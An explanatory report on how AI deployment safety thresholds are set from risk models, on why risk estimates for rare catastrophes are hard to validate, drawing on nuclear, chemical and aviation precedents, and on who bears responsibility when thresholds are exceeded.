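# Setting AI Deployment Safety Thresholds from Unvalidated Risk Models, and Who Is Responsible When They Are Exceeded

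## What a deployment safety threshold is and what counts as exceeding it

A deployment safety threshold is a limit, set in advance, that an AI developer or regulator uses to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. These thresholds mainly concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, and a few severe dangers such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI systems. If a model exceeds the limit, the developer has to add safeguards, restrict access or delay release; otherwise, release can go ahead as usual. Relying on a single test score can obscure three separate questions: how likely harm is, how much of it is acceptable and who bears it.

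### From a hazard to a decision

The procedure comes from older safety-critical industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sets out the order that general risk-management standards follow. Before release, an organisation first decides what level of risk is acceptable, then looks for hazards, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, and compares the result with that level. If the risk is too high, it adds protections and assesses again.

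If an AI model writes code and persuasive text well, criminals might use it to attack computer systems. That possibility is a hazard, or source of potential harm. A risk model is an explicit account of how a hazard turns into harm. Ziosi and colleagues sketch one in which criminal groups with moderate resources use AI to harvest email addresses, generate malicious software and write convincing phishing messages to hold small businesses' data to ransom. In this scenario, each step takes less skill and time, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often.

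Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put such an account into a formula:

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × probability of success × loss per success

The probability that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the probabilities of success at each step. An attacker has to get into the network, move through it and then steal or lock the data, and failing at any step ends the attack. Help with the hardest step therefore raises the probability of success far more than help with a step that attackers already manage.

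Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year without the model, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000, for expected losses of $20 million. With the model freely available, attempts rise to 12,000 and the success rate to 4%, so expected losses rise to $48 million. The improvement in the criminals' success is called uplift. The additional $28 million is the model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what other available models and tools already pose. Marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. If a competitor had already released an equally useful model, the second release might add almost nothing, even though losses would still be $48 million. Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines like this can let total risk climb unnoticed.

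The next step is to set the acceptance criterion, which is the amount of risk that is tolerable, for example $10 million a year in additional expected losses. Somebody has to choose that number, because it doesn't follow from the arithmetic above.

A developer cannot watch real criminals use a model before releasing it, so it needs something it can measure beforehand. It can work backwards through the risk model from a level of harm to a success rate. At 12,000 attempts, additional losses reach $10 million when the success rate reaches 2.5%. The developer then has to judge which test result corresponds to a 2.5% success rate in the world, which is the weakest step in the procedure. One candidate test has a model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Anterola and colleagues propose stronger safeguards for any model that can complete the whole attack within a fixed computing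 budget. They justify this trigger by the observed jump from models that never finished the attack to models that sometimes do, rather than by the harm model they built. A careful developer would also leave a safety margin by acting before a model reaches the level it considers dangerous, because tests can miss abilities and users can find new ones after release.

Suppose the model completes the simulated attack. The developer then limits access to verified security professionals, trains the model to refuse suspicious requests and monitors use. It estimates that these safeguards cut the additional harm by three quarters, to $7 million. This remaining harm is called the residual risk, and it is below the $10 million criterion. The developer can therefore release the model with these safeguards and explain its reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system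 is safe enough for a stated use. If the estimate had been $15 million, the developer would have had to add more safeguards or hold the model back.

The real figures are much larger and much less certain. In Anterola and colleagues' illustrative calculation, public access to one of the most capable models of April 2026 adds about $68 billion a year in expected cyber losses. To bring that under $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut effective exposure to roughly 1.5% of its level under public access. The inputs are their own assumptions, and they present the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check, without evidence that any existing access scheme meets it. The calculation still shows how the same model can be unacceptable with open access and acceptable behind strong controls.

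### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

The example contains two of the three kinds of limit in use. The $10 million figure is a risk threshold, a limit stated as a likelihood and severity of harm. The simulated attack is a capability threshold, a limit stated as something a model can do. The third is the compute threshold, a limit on the amount of computation used in training. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that each serves a different purpose.

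Compute is the easiest to measure. A developer can forecast it before training begins, and more training computation has generally meant a more capable model. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But training compute doesn't measure how good a model is at breaking into networks, and better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computation. It also leaves out the computation a model uses when it runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates this with an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training in one design and only 10²⁴ in another that makes up the difference with repeated attempts and longer reasoning. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Researchers disagree about even this limited use.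 *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a split between those who favour well-designed compute thresholds, those who would avoid them as poor proxies, and those who would combine them with measures closer to risk.

Capability is closer to harm, and developers can test it directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls capability thresholds the most common kind in company policies and an effective compromise between the other two. But they don't account for factors outside the model, such as how many criminals want to use it, how well their targets defend themselves, and whether dangerous users can get access. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and seldom asked how likely that was, which can make a limit too strict or too loose.

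Defining a threshold as a given score on a given test settles whether a model has crossed it, which a vague phrase like "significant help to attackers" leaves open to argument. But the exact threshold may no longer track the danger. Interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) raised this problem about limits on AI systems that do AI research. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying risk. The same problem seems to apply to thresholds for cyberattacks.

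A risk threshold avoids the proxy problem because it is defined in terms of harm itself. A company that states its limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit can also see whether it is treating one danger more leniently than the other. The drawback is that somebody has to estimate the risk. There is little data on past incidents, so expert judgement has to fill the gaps, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they decide. This is sensible, but the capability thresholds still depend partly on the unreliable estimate, and a later reader who sees only the test and the pass mark may not know that.

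The vocabulary is not settled either. OpenAI's 2023 policy used "risk thresholds" for limits that, as Koessler and colleagues point out, concern what a model can do.

### Three kinds of exceedance

"The threshold was exceeded" can mean that a model exceeded a capability threshold, that the estimated residual risk exceeded the acceptance criterion, or that actual harm exceeded the level people expected or a law defines. People can easily mistake a report of one for a report of another. The invented cyber example shows how one can happen without another.

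The model that completed the simulated attack exceeded its capability threshold. Its estimated residual risk was still within the criterion, at $7 million, and perhaps no criminal obtained it. Exceeding a capability threshold in this way is a signal to add protections, and the developer added them.

Suppose a weaker model fails the simulated attack every time, and the developer releases it with ordinary safeguards. Criminals could still use it to write phishing messages in bulk. An analyst estimates that attempts will rise from 10,000 to 16,000 a year with the success rate unchanged at 2%, which raises expected losses from $20 million to $32 million. The additional $12 million violates the acceptance criterion even though the model has passed no capability threshold, because the test measured skilled intrusion and not the volume of attempts that causes the harm. Similarly, in Anterola and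 colleagues' calculation, about 73% of the additional harm comes from phishing, email fraud and commodity malware, though they call that split a modelling choice and not a finding. The estimated increase may also never occur, since criminals may keep using their old tools.

Finally, suppose a model fails the test and its estimated additional harm is $5 million. One gang uses it to attack a software supplier that serves hundreds of firms, causing $60 million in losses. Actual harm is twelve times the estimate, though neither of the other limits has been exceeded. The risk model may have left out attacks through suppliers. The estimate could also have been right and the year a bad one, since an expected value is an average over good and bad years, and a single event is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

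Legal definitions of harm complicate this further. California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The $60 million attack is far below that damage threshold. Anterola and colleagues caution about their own totals that even billions of dollars in yearly losses would not meet the definition if they came from many small frauds.

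A model can also exceed a threshold only if someone has set one. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI judged that the model had reached the "High" cyber level in its policy, and it introduced safeguards and a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the more capable model did not exceed one, and any precautions the company took were not triggered by one.

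In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts. Most agreed that when a threshold is exceeded, companies should make this public and inform key stakeholders, but the experts did not agree on what else companies should do.

### How thresholds entered AI policy

Companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. These frameworks are policies that link capability thresholds to safeguards and release decisions. In October 2023, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) urged the major companies, in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, to make "if-then commitments" to take specific safety measures if they found specific dangerous capabilities in their systems. They called for detailed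 commitments, open to independent scrutiny, that would fill the gap until regulation arrived.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea, explained it in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or even development until they are. His example is a model that could guide someone through making a chemical or biological weapon. Its developer could deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. The appeal is partly political, because people who disagree about whether such a model is close can still agree on what to do if one appears.

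The idea became an international pledge on 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai among them. AGORA's archive copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits signatories to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They promised to go ahead only if they assess that residual risk would stay below those thresholds and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all. Companies may define the thresholds using capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which a model operates. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work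 on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations agreed at the same summit to work on shared risk thresholds.

Four more companies joined later, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty had not published the framework they promised. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in 2025 several developers announced either that new models had set off early-warning alerts or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

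Nobody has validated the step from capability to catastrophic harm by testing whether the risk models' outputs match the real risk. Completing an attack on a simulated network is evidence of skill, but it doesn't measure how often real crimes would succeed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, concludes that there is no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. It lists validation among the open questions, along with who should build the models and who should check them.

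A threshold also does not settle who is responsible for what happens when it is exceeded, or for harm that occurs while a developer stays within it. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation the US regulator, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Under the Seoul commitments, a company takes outside input but sets its own threshold, assesses its own model and makes its own decision. The commitments require signatories to assign roles and responsibilities internally, but do not specify who compensates the victims of the $60 million attack if the developer kept to every limit it had set. In 2023, Bengio and colleagues had asked for both if-then commitments and legal accountability for harms that developers could reasonably foresee and prevent, but the Seoul text includes only the if-then commitments.

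## Why a risk model for rare catastrophes is hard to validate

Suppose a developer estimates that releasing an AI model will add $7 million a year in expected harm. If the harm is frequent, analysts can validate the risk model behind that estimate by counting events and comparing the count with the model's prediction. They can't do this for a catastrophe that has never happened, so they must rely on weaker tests. People may call a risk model "validated" after any of these tests, though each supports a different conclusion.

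### What validation can mean

The most direct way to test a risk model is to compare its predictions with outcomes. Insurers can check a model of flood risk against decades of flood records, and if it keeps predicting about the right number of floods, they have some reason to trust it. They have less reason to trust it for a flood far larger than any on record, because the model may not be accurate at that size.

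Analysts can also compare estimates from independent teams that study the same system. If the estimates are similar, they depend more on the system than on who did the work. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) treats this agreement as a precondition for accuracy. When two estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, at least one must be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. But teams that agree can still all be wrong, especially if they took their failure rates from the same handbook.

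A reviewer can examine the structure of a risk model, asking whether each step plausibly leads to the next and whether the analysts left out a route to harm. This can expose errors before anyone is hurt, but it gives little idea of how far off the final risk estimate is.

Reviewers can also check the quality of the assessment process. Rae and colleagues organised this kind of checking into a maturity model, in which an assessment reaches each higher level by eliminating specific flaws. At level one, the written record is too thin for an outsider to reconstruct what the analysts did. At level two, outsiders can follow the work, but it contains errors much larger than the uncertainty the analysts set out to measure. They may have ignored human error or software faults, or arrived at a result that exactly meets the required target. At level three, the remaining flaws are about as large as the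 underlying uncertainty, so the result gives a rough picture of the risk. At level four, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the data and the state of the science.

By this standard, a developer that published only its conclusion that an AI model was safe enough would be at level one, however good its private analysis was. Moving up the ladder removes known reasons to distrust a risk estimate but doesn't show that the estimate is right. Rae and colleagues call the ladder a hypothesis that still needs testing.

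Quantitative risk analysis puts numbers on the likelihood and size of accidents. In a literature review, *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017) note that several industries use it for design and licensing, but that there is much less research on whether it is valid. They ask what evidence there is that an analysis is valid for its stated purpose. The purpose matters because an analysis can be good enough for choosing between two valves but not for declaring a plant safe. No particular industry seems to have made a habit of validation, either. *The State of the Practice in Validation of Model-Based Safety Analysis* covers 151 articles published between 2010 and 2019 and finds no relationship between how often researchers considered validation and the industry or type of model they studied.

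### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

A European project that ran from 1998 to 2001 tested agreement between risk analysts by having seven teams from regulators, consultancies and research institutes analyse the same ammonia storage plant (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*). The teams received the same documents, visited the site and could put questions to its staff. Six of them calculated how often various accidents would happen. The seventh counted how many independent failures would have to coincide before each accident could occur.

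The calculated frequencies differed widely. For a rupture of the arm that unloads ammonia from trucks, estimates ranged from about once in 270 years to about once in 6.7 million years, a 25,000-fold difference. Some of the spread came from ambiguous instructions. For example, when the teams estimated how often a certain ten-inch pipe would break, they assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres.

The coordinators then set common assumptions about pipe lengths, deliveries and hours of use, and the teams recalculated. The gap for the ten-inch pipe fell from 20,000-fold to 6-fold. For the unloading arm, the gap was still 14,000-fold, and for a bursting truck tank it grew from about 150-fold to about 3,000-fold.

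One team's estimate accounted for most of the disagreement about the unloading arm. The team considered four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves while connected, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. Generic failure data existed only for the first, so the team had to guess how likely the other three were, and those guesses made up most of its total. Lauridsen and colleagues treat the result as exceptionally pessimistic and note that without it the spread would shrink to a factor of 10 to 100. But the team had tried to include causes that the generic data left out, and nothing in the exercise could establish whether its answer was less accurate than the others.

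For the rupture of a pressurised tank, the teams' estimates of the distance at which the gas would still kill 1% of the people exposed ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. A planner using this distance to decide where to allow houses would have set very different boundaries depending on which team they had hired.

Rae and colleagues looked at several such exercises and found that differences of more than three orders of magnitude were common, with some reaching six. They conclude that total risk figures are not accurate enough to compare with a target. The teams came much closer on pipes once they shared assumptions, but assuming the same length of pipe adds no information about how often pipes break.

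The six teams that calculated frequencies agreed much more closely on which accidents were more likely than on the frequencies themselves. All six ranked a bursting truck tank among the least likely accidents. The seventh team ranked it among the most likely, because that team counted the barriers against each accident without assessing how strong they were. So agreement on rankings also depended partly on a shared method.

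### How little an event-free record can prove

Perhaps a long enough safe record could make up for the weakness of the models. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is *p* for one system in one year, and analysts observe *n* independent system-years. The chance that they see no catastrophe is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ

To say with 95% confidence that the annual rate of a catastrophe is below p, analysts need an event-free record long enough that, if the rate were p, the chance of seeing no events would be only 5%. That chance is e⁻ⁿᵖ for a record of n system-years, and setting it to 0.05 gives np = ln 20, or about 3. An event-free record therefore bounds the rate at about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year takes about 30,000 event-free system-years, or 300 years of running a hundred identical systems.

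Short operating records barely help distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one. Rae and colleagues give the example of a plant that runs for forty years without an accident, after its analysts predicted one accident in a million years. If the true rate were one in a thousand years, a thousand times higher than predicted, the plant would still have had a 96% chance of the same record.

Validation is harder for AI because developers replace their models so quickly. Twenty models that each ran for three years without a catastrophe would give 60 system-years of data, and an upper bound of 5% a year on each model's chance of catastrophe. That bound assumes the models are comparable and independent, but they differ in ability and share many users and attackers. Counting conversations instead of years doesn't help, because a billion safe conversations would give an upper bound of 3 in a billion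 per conversation, which still allows for about three catastrophes in the next billion.

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with the software that flies aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers a system with a target failure probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. If the system met that target, the average wait to see one failure would be more than a million years for testers running a single copy, and 114 years for testers running 10,000 copies.

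Society can have good reason to demand a level of safety that nobody can demonstrate by testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at a rate of one failure per billion hours, there is about a 10% chance that at least one aircraft in a fleet of 1,000 will suffer such a failure over 30 years.

Fixing faults as testing reveals them gives diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from a command and control system whose engineers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, and the ones that remain cause failures rarely and take a long time to find. A repair can also introduce a new fault,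 so confidence in the repaired program has to come partly from running it again for a long time. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that test results apply only to the conditions of the test, since a program that is reliable for one group of users can be unreliable for another.

Another approach is to combine several parts that are each easier to test. Butler and Finelli examine a design in which three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the chance of this is about 1 in 100 million per hour. Without independence, it could be as high as about 1 in 100 per hour, because programmers may make the same mistake on the same hard case. To establish independence by experiment, testers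 would have to measure how often versions fail together, but these joint failures are as rare as the system failure they were trying to avoid measuring.

AI risk models multiply the probabilities of the steps in an attack. If an attack has five independent steps and the attacker has a 10% chance of completing each, the attack succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. If the same skill determines success at all five steps, it succeeds once in ten. Jackson and colleagues note that most current AI risk models assume the steps are independent and that this is rarely justified, since an AI model that helps to write malicious software probably also helps to hide it.

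### The chance that the analysis is wrong

When no record is long enough, an estimate of catastrophic risk rests on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a standard rule of probability:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the analysis is sound. A typical safety report provides only one of these quantities, P(X|A), which is the probability of the catastrophe if the analysis is sound.

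Suppose analysts claim a risk of 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that their analysis is flawed and the risk is actually 1 in 1,000. The 99% chance that the analysis is sound contributes about 1 in a million to the overall risk (0.99 × 1 in a million), and the 1% chance that it is flawed contributes 10 in a million (0.01 × 1 in 1,000). The total is about 11 in a million, eleven times what the analysts claimed.

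About nine-tenths of this risk comes from the possibility of a flaw, so refining the original calculation barely reduces it. If the analysts lowered their figure to 1 in a billion, the total would fall only from 11 to 10 in a million. An independent check that cut the chance of a flaw from 1% to 0.1% would reduce it to 2 in a million.

A risk estimate can be wrong because the underlying theory is flawed, because analysts misapply the theory to the case, or because they make an arithmetic error. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. According to Ord and colleagues, the designers understood the physics, but their model left out a lithium reaction that supplied most of the energy.

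"Probing the Improbable" uses the Large Hadron Collider at CERN as its main test case, but it also covers the safety argument for an earlier particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared that the Brookhaven machine might create a kind of matter that would consume the Earth, and an influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. A 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give roughly a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere, far larger than the risk the argument was supposed to rule out. The argument did have a gap, because it used the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural cosmic rays as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. The collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed this. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower,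 but the operators had not known that when they switched the machine on.

If an analysis puts a risk at 1 in a million, the possibility that the analysis is flawed raises the overall estimate, because the true risk can be lower by at most 1 in a million but higher by far more. For an ordinary estimate, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. The correction is therefore important only for very small claimed risks. It would barely change an estimate of yearly losses from online fraud, but if a developer claims that releasing a model has only a tiny chance of contributing to a pandemic, the correction could be much larger than the claimed risk.

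It is hard to estimate either the 1% chance that the analysis is flawed or the 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe if it is. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and they regard retractions as a lower limit on serious errors. They concede that we have very little idea of the risk if the analysis is flawed. Without a guess at that risk, we can say only that the total risk in the example is at most about 1%.

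*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues for treating such doubt formally, and expects that experts will still have to judge how large it is. Methods for calculating confidence have a poor record so far. *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?* (Pasman and Rogers) describes a test of twelve methods for rating confidence in a safety argument. The testers found a case for each method in which it gave an implausible answer.

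Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations independently, and that analysts look for separate arguments, so that a flaw in one does not undermine the others. They also suggest that one team try to estimate the risk objectively while another tries to demonstrate danger, with each criticising the other's work in turn.

### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced most of these problems in the 1970s. Its Reactor Safety Study, published in 1975 and led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, was the first large attempt to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. The study used fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and event trees, which work forwards from an initial failure to the events that could follow. It then assigned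 a probability to each branch.

The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. American commercial reactors had run for only a few hundred years in total, and by the 3/n rule, even 300 years without a core melt would have put an upper bound of only 1 in 100 per year on the rate. Rae and colleagues point to the study's event frequencies of 9 in 10 million per reactor per year, and argue that stating such a number implies an ability to measure risk that precisely. The executive summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from air crashes, dam failures and meteorites, and the comparison was very favourable to reactors.

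After the study drew heavy criticism, the commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in 1978. The group considered the method sound and wanted regulators to use it more widely. It could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it judged that the analysts had greatly understated their uncertainty. It also found the calculations hard to trace and the executive summary a poor description of the study. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not consider the study's estimate of overall risk reliable.

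Two months later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The study had identified small leaks and human error as major contributors to risk when regulators were concentrating on the sudden break of a large pipe, and the accident supported its judgment about what deserved attention.

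The accident is weaker evidence about the total. If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a melt in 400 reactor-years would have been about 2%. That is a reason to suspect the estimate was too low, but one event cannot settle it, and the study had not analysed that make of reactor.

### What can stand in for outcomes in AI

Jackson and colleagues name the Reactor Safety Study as an inspiration for AI risk modelling. They add that its methods suit systems for which analysts can list the possible failures in advance, which is much harder to do for a general-purpose AI model.

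The catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the models. Near misses could partly substitute for them, but few people document them well. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, the common databases of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI played a part, and sources disagree widely about the damage. As attackers build AI into their normal work, it also gets harder to find out how successful they would have been without it. The experts at the workshop behind the paper suggested several partial substitutes for the missing evidence.

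Sensitivity analysis means changing one input at a time to see how much the result moves. In the invented cyber example, the $7 million of residual risk assumed that criminals using the model succeed in 4% of their attempts. If the success rate is really 5%, the residual risk is $10 million, the most the developer had decided to accept. The developer could therefore concentrate on measuring the success rate better. But the analysis varies only what is already in the risk model, so if the analysts forgot attacks through software suppliers, it will not reveal the omission.

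Partial validation tests one step in a risk model. For example, researchers can recruit novices, give some of them access to an AI model, and compare how well they do at a hacking challenge with how well the others do. The result can confirm or correct the uplift assumed in the risk model. The experiment does not measure how many criminals will try or how their victims will respond. Even if researchers tested every step separately, they would need to know whether the steps were independent before multiplying the estimates.

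In backtesting, analysts run a risk model on past conditions and compare its output with what happened. If the model estimates last year's losses at $20 million but victims lost $200 million, the model is flawed. Backtesting works best for frequent, minor harms. For rare ones, Pasman and Rogers describe a method from the process industries. Analysts collect 20 or 30 years of records of alarms, shutdowns and small leaks across a whole sector, then use an event tree to estimate how often such incidents would lead to disaster. AI lacks the decades of consistent records and the reasonably stable technology that this method requires.

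Comparing several risk models can show how much a conclusion depends on one set of assumptions. Jackson and colleagues favour this approach and liken it to weather forecasting, where forecasters combine models and give more weight to those that predict well. Forecasters can set these weights because they find out every day which models were right, but people who model AI catastrophes have no outcomes to use. If their models agree, the reason may be shared data, experts or assumptions about how attacks work. Disagreement is perhaps more useful, since it at least points to the assumptions that need investigation.

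The workshop participants also wanted modellers to keep a list of their assumptions, with the evidence for each, and to revise the risk model when new evidence undermines an assumption. This would stop a model from going out of date unnoticed, but it cannot show that the model was right to begin with.

### Ranking safeguards and setting limits

Defenders of quantitative risk analysis sometimes emphasize the benefits of doing the analysis rather than the overall risk figure. In 2004, the nuclear engineer George Apostolakis answered press criticism of the method by arguing that working through the numbers helps people set priorities among accident scenarios, communicate across disciplines and see where they need more research. Rae and colleagues note that he chose not to defend the overall figure. Jackson and colleagues make a similar case for AI. Two risk models may give very different estimates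 of yearly losses and still show the same safeguard to be more effective than another.

The ammonia project and Three Mile Island both give this defence some support. It also makes mathematical sense, because if a risk model overstates all harm by a factor of ten, the safeguard that removes the most harm still ranks first. Rae and colleagues believe the method probably helps people design safer systems, but they found no controlled evidence that it does so better than cheaper methods that don't use numbers.

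A risk model ranks options wrongly when its errors affect some options more than others. For example, a cyber risk model that covers skilled intrusions but leaves out bulk fraud will rank safeguards against intrusions above those against fraud, even if fraud causes most of the damage.

Checking a risk against a limit requires a much more accurate estimate than ranking safeguards does, because a limit applies to the absolute size of the risk. If the developer's $7 million estimate is too low by a factor of ten, the ranking of its safeguards may be unaffected, but the residual risk is seven times the acceptable level. Rae and colleagues give an example from aviation. If the limit is 10 dangerous faults in 10 million flight hours and the estimate is 8, the estimate is useful only if its error is smaller than 2. None of the benchmark exercises came close to that precision.

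An imprecise estimate can still show whether a limit is exceeded if it is far enough from that limit. In the ammonia project, the coordinators invented a crowded neighbourhood around the plant and compared the results with a Dutch limit. At a frequency of 1 in 100,000 years, the limit allowed an accident affecting 10 people. The teams' estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000, so a regulator would have reached the same conclusion with any of them. An AI developer could try requiring a very large gap between its estimate and its limit, but it would first need to know how large the error might be, and it has no outcomes from which to learn that.

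Rae and colleagues think that many of the same flaws affect assessments made in words, so giving up on numbers would not solve the problem. A better response is to be careful about which conclusions an estimate can support. Jackson and colleagues observe that many AI risk models cover only some of the ways harm could occur, so their totals may work as lower bounds. If such a total is above the acceptance criterion, the developer has good reason to withhold the AI model, provided the risk from the included scenarios has not been exaggerated. But the developer cannot conclude from a total below the criterion that the risk is acceptable, because the omitted scenarios could add any amount.

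## How estimates of catastrophic AI risk are produced

There is no record of AI-assisted catastrophes to count, so analysts describe how an attack would unfold, put a number on each part, and combine the numbers. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) call the first step scenario building and the other two risk estimation. In their view, AI researchers too often do scenario building and risk estimation separately, and end up putting numbers on whatever is easiest to measure, usually an AI model's score on a test.

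### Six steps from a scenario to a dollar figure

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has developed a procedure that combines the two tasks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides the procedure into six steps and uses cyberattacks as an example.

Analysts first choose which scenarios to model. They list kinds of attacker, target and method, which gives 560 combinations in the cyber case. They then drop the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence networks, and favour attacks that are already common and that AI seems likely to help with. This biases the selection towards familiar crimes. Murray and colleagues accept this bias because they expect entirely new kinds of attack to make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

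They then break yearly harm into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. Anterola and colleagues use the same breakdown but treat the first two as one factor, the total number of attempts. The probability of success breaks down further into a probability for each step of the attack, and how finely to divide the steps is a matter of judgement. Narrow steps are easier for experts to estimate and easier to match to a test of an AI model. But a detailed list of steps leaves out routes that an expert would have allowed for when judging the attack as a whole. Experts may also picture different methods at different steps, so that their combined estimates don't match any attack that someone would carry out.

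Analysts next estimate a baseline, the value of each factor in a world where attackers get no useful help from AI. They base it on incident reports and crime statistics, and a specialist reviews it. To test this review, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one person reviewing one risk model. Reviewers also can't correct a number without better information, which is hard to get because criminals don't publish their failed attempts and victims often don't disclose successful ones.

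The fourth step is to choose a measure of AI ability for each factor. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They consider trials with human participants more informative, but such trials are expensive and apply only to the AI model tested. They rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and select about five that range from easy to hard.

Experts then estimate what test performance implies for crime. For each selected task, they assume that an AI model can reliably solve that task but nothing harder, and estimate how the factor would change if criminals had full access to the model. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value is within that range. After discussing their answers as a group, they answer again in private. This is a form of expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting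 and combining experts' probability estimates.

Finally, a computer combines the answers. It turns each one into a curve of more and less likely values. For a quantity such as the number of attackers, the mean of the curve is:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If a curve runs from 50 to 450 attackers and peaks at 100, its mean is 150, because the long upper tail pulls the mean above the best guess. The computer picks an expert at random, draws one value for every factor from that expert's curves, multiplies them, and repeats this many times. Because all the values in a draw come from the same expert, a pessimist's views are not mixed with an optimist's. The output is a range of yearly losses with a probability for each part, so a developer can state, for example, that it is 90% confident losses will exceed $1 billion.

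### What the method found about cyberattacks

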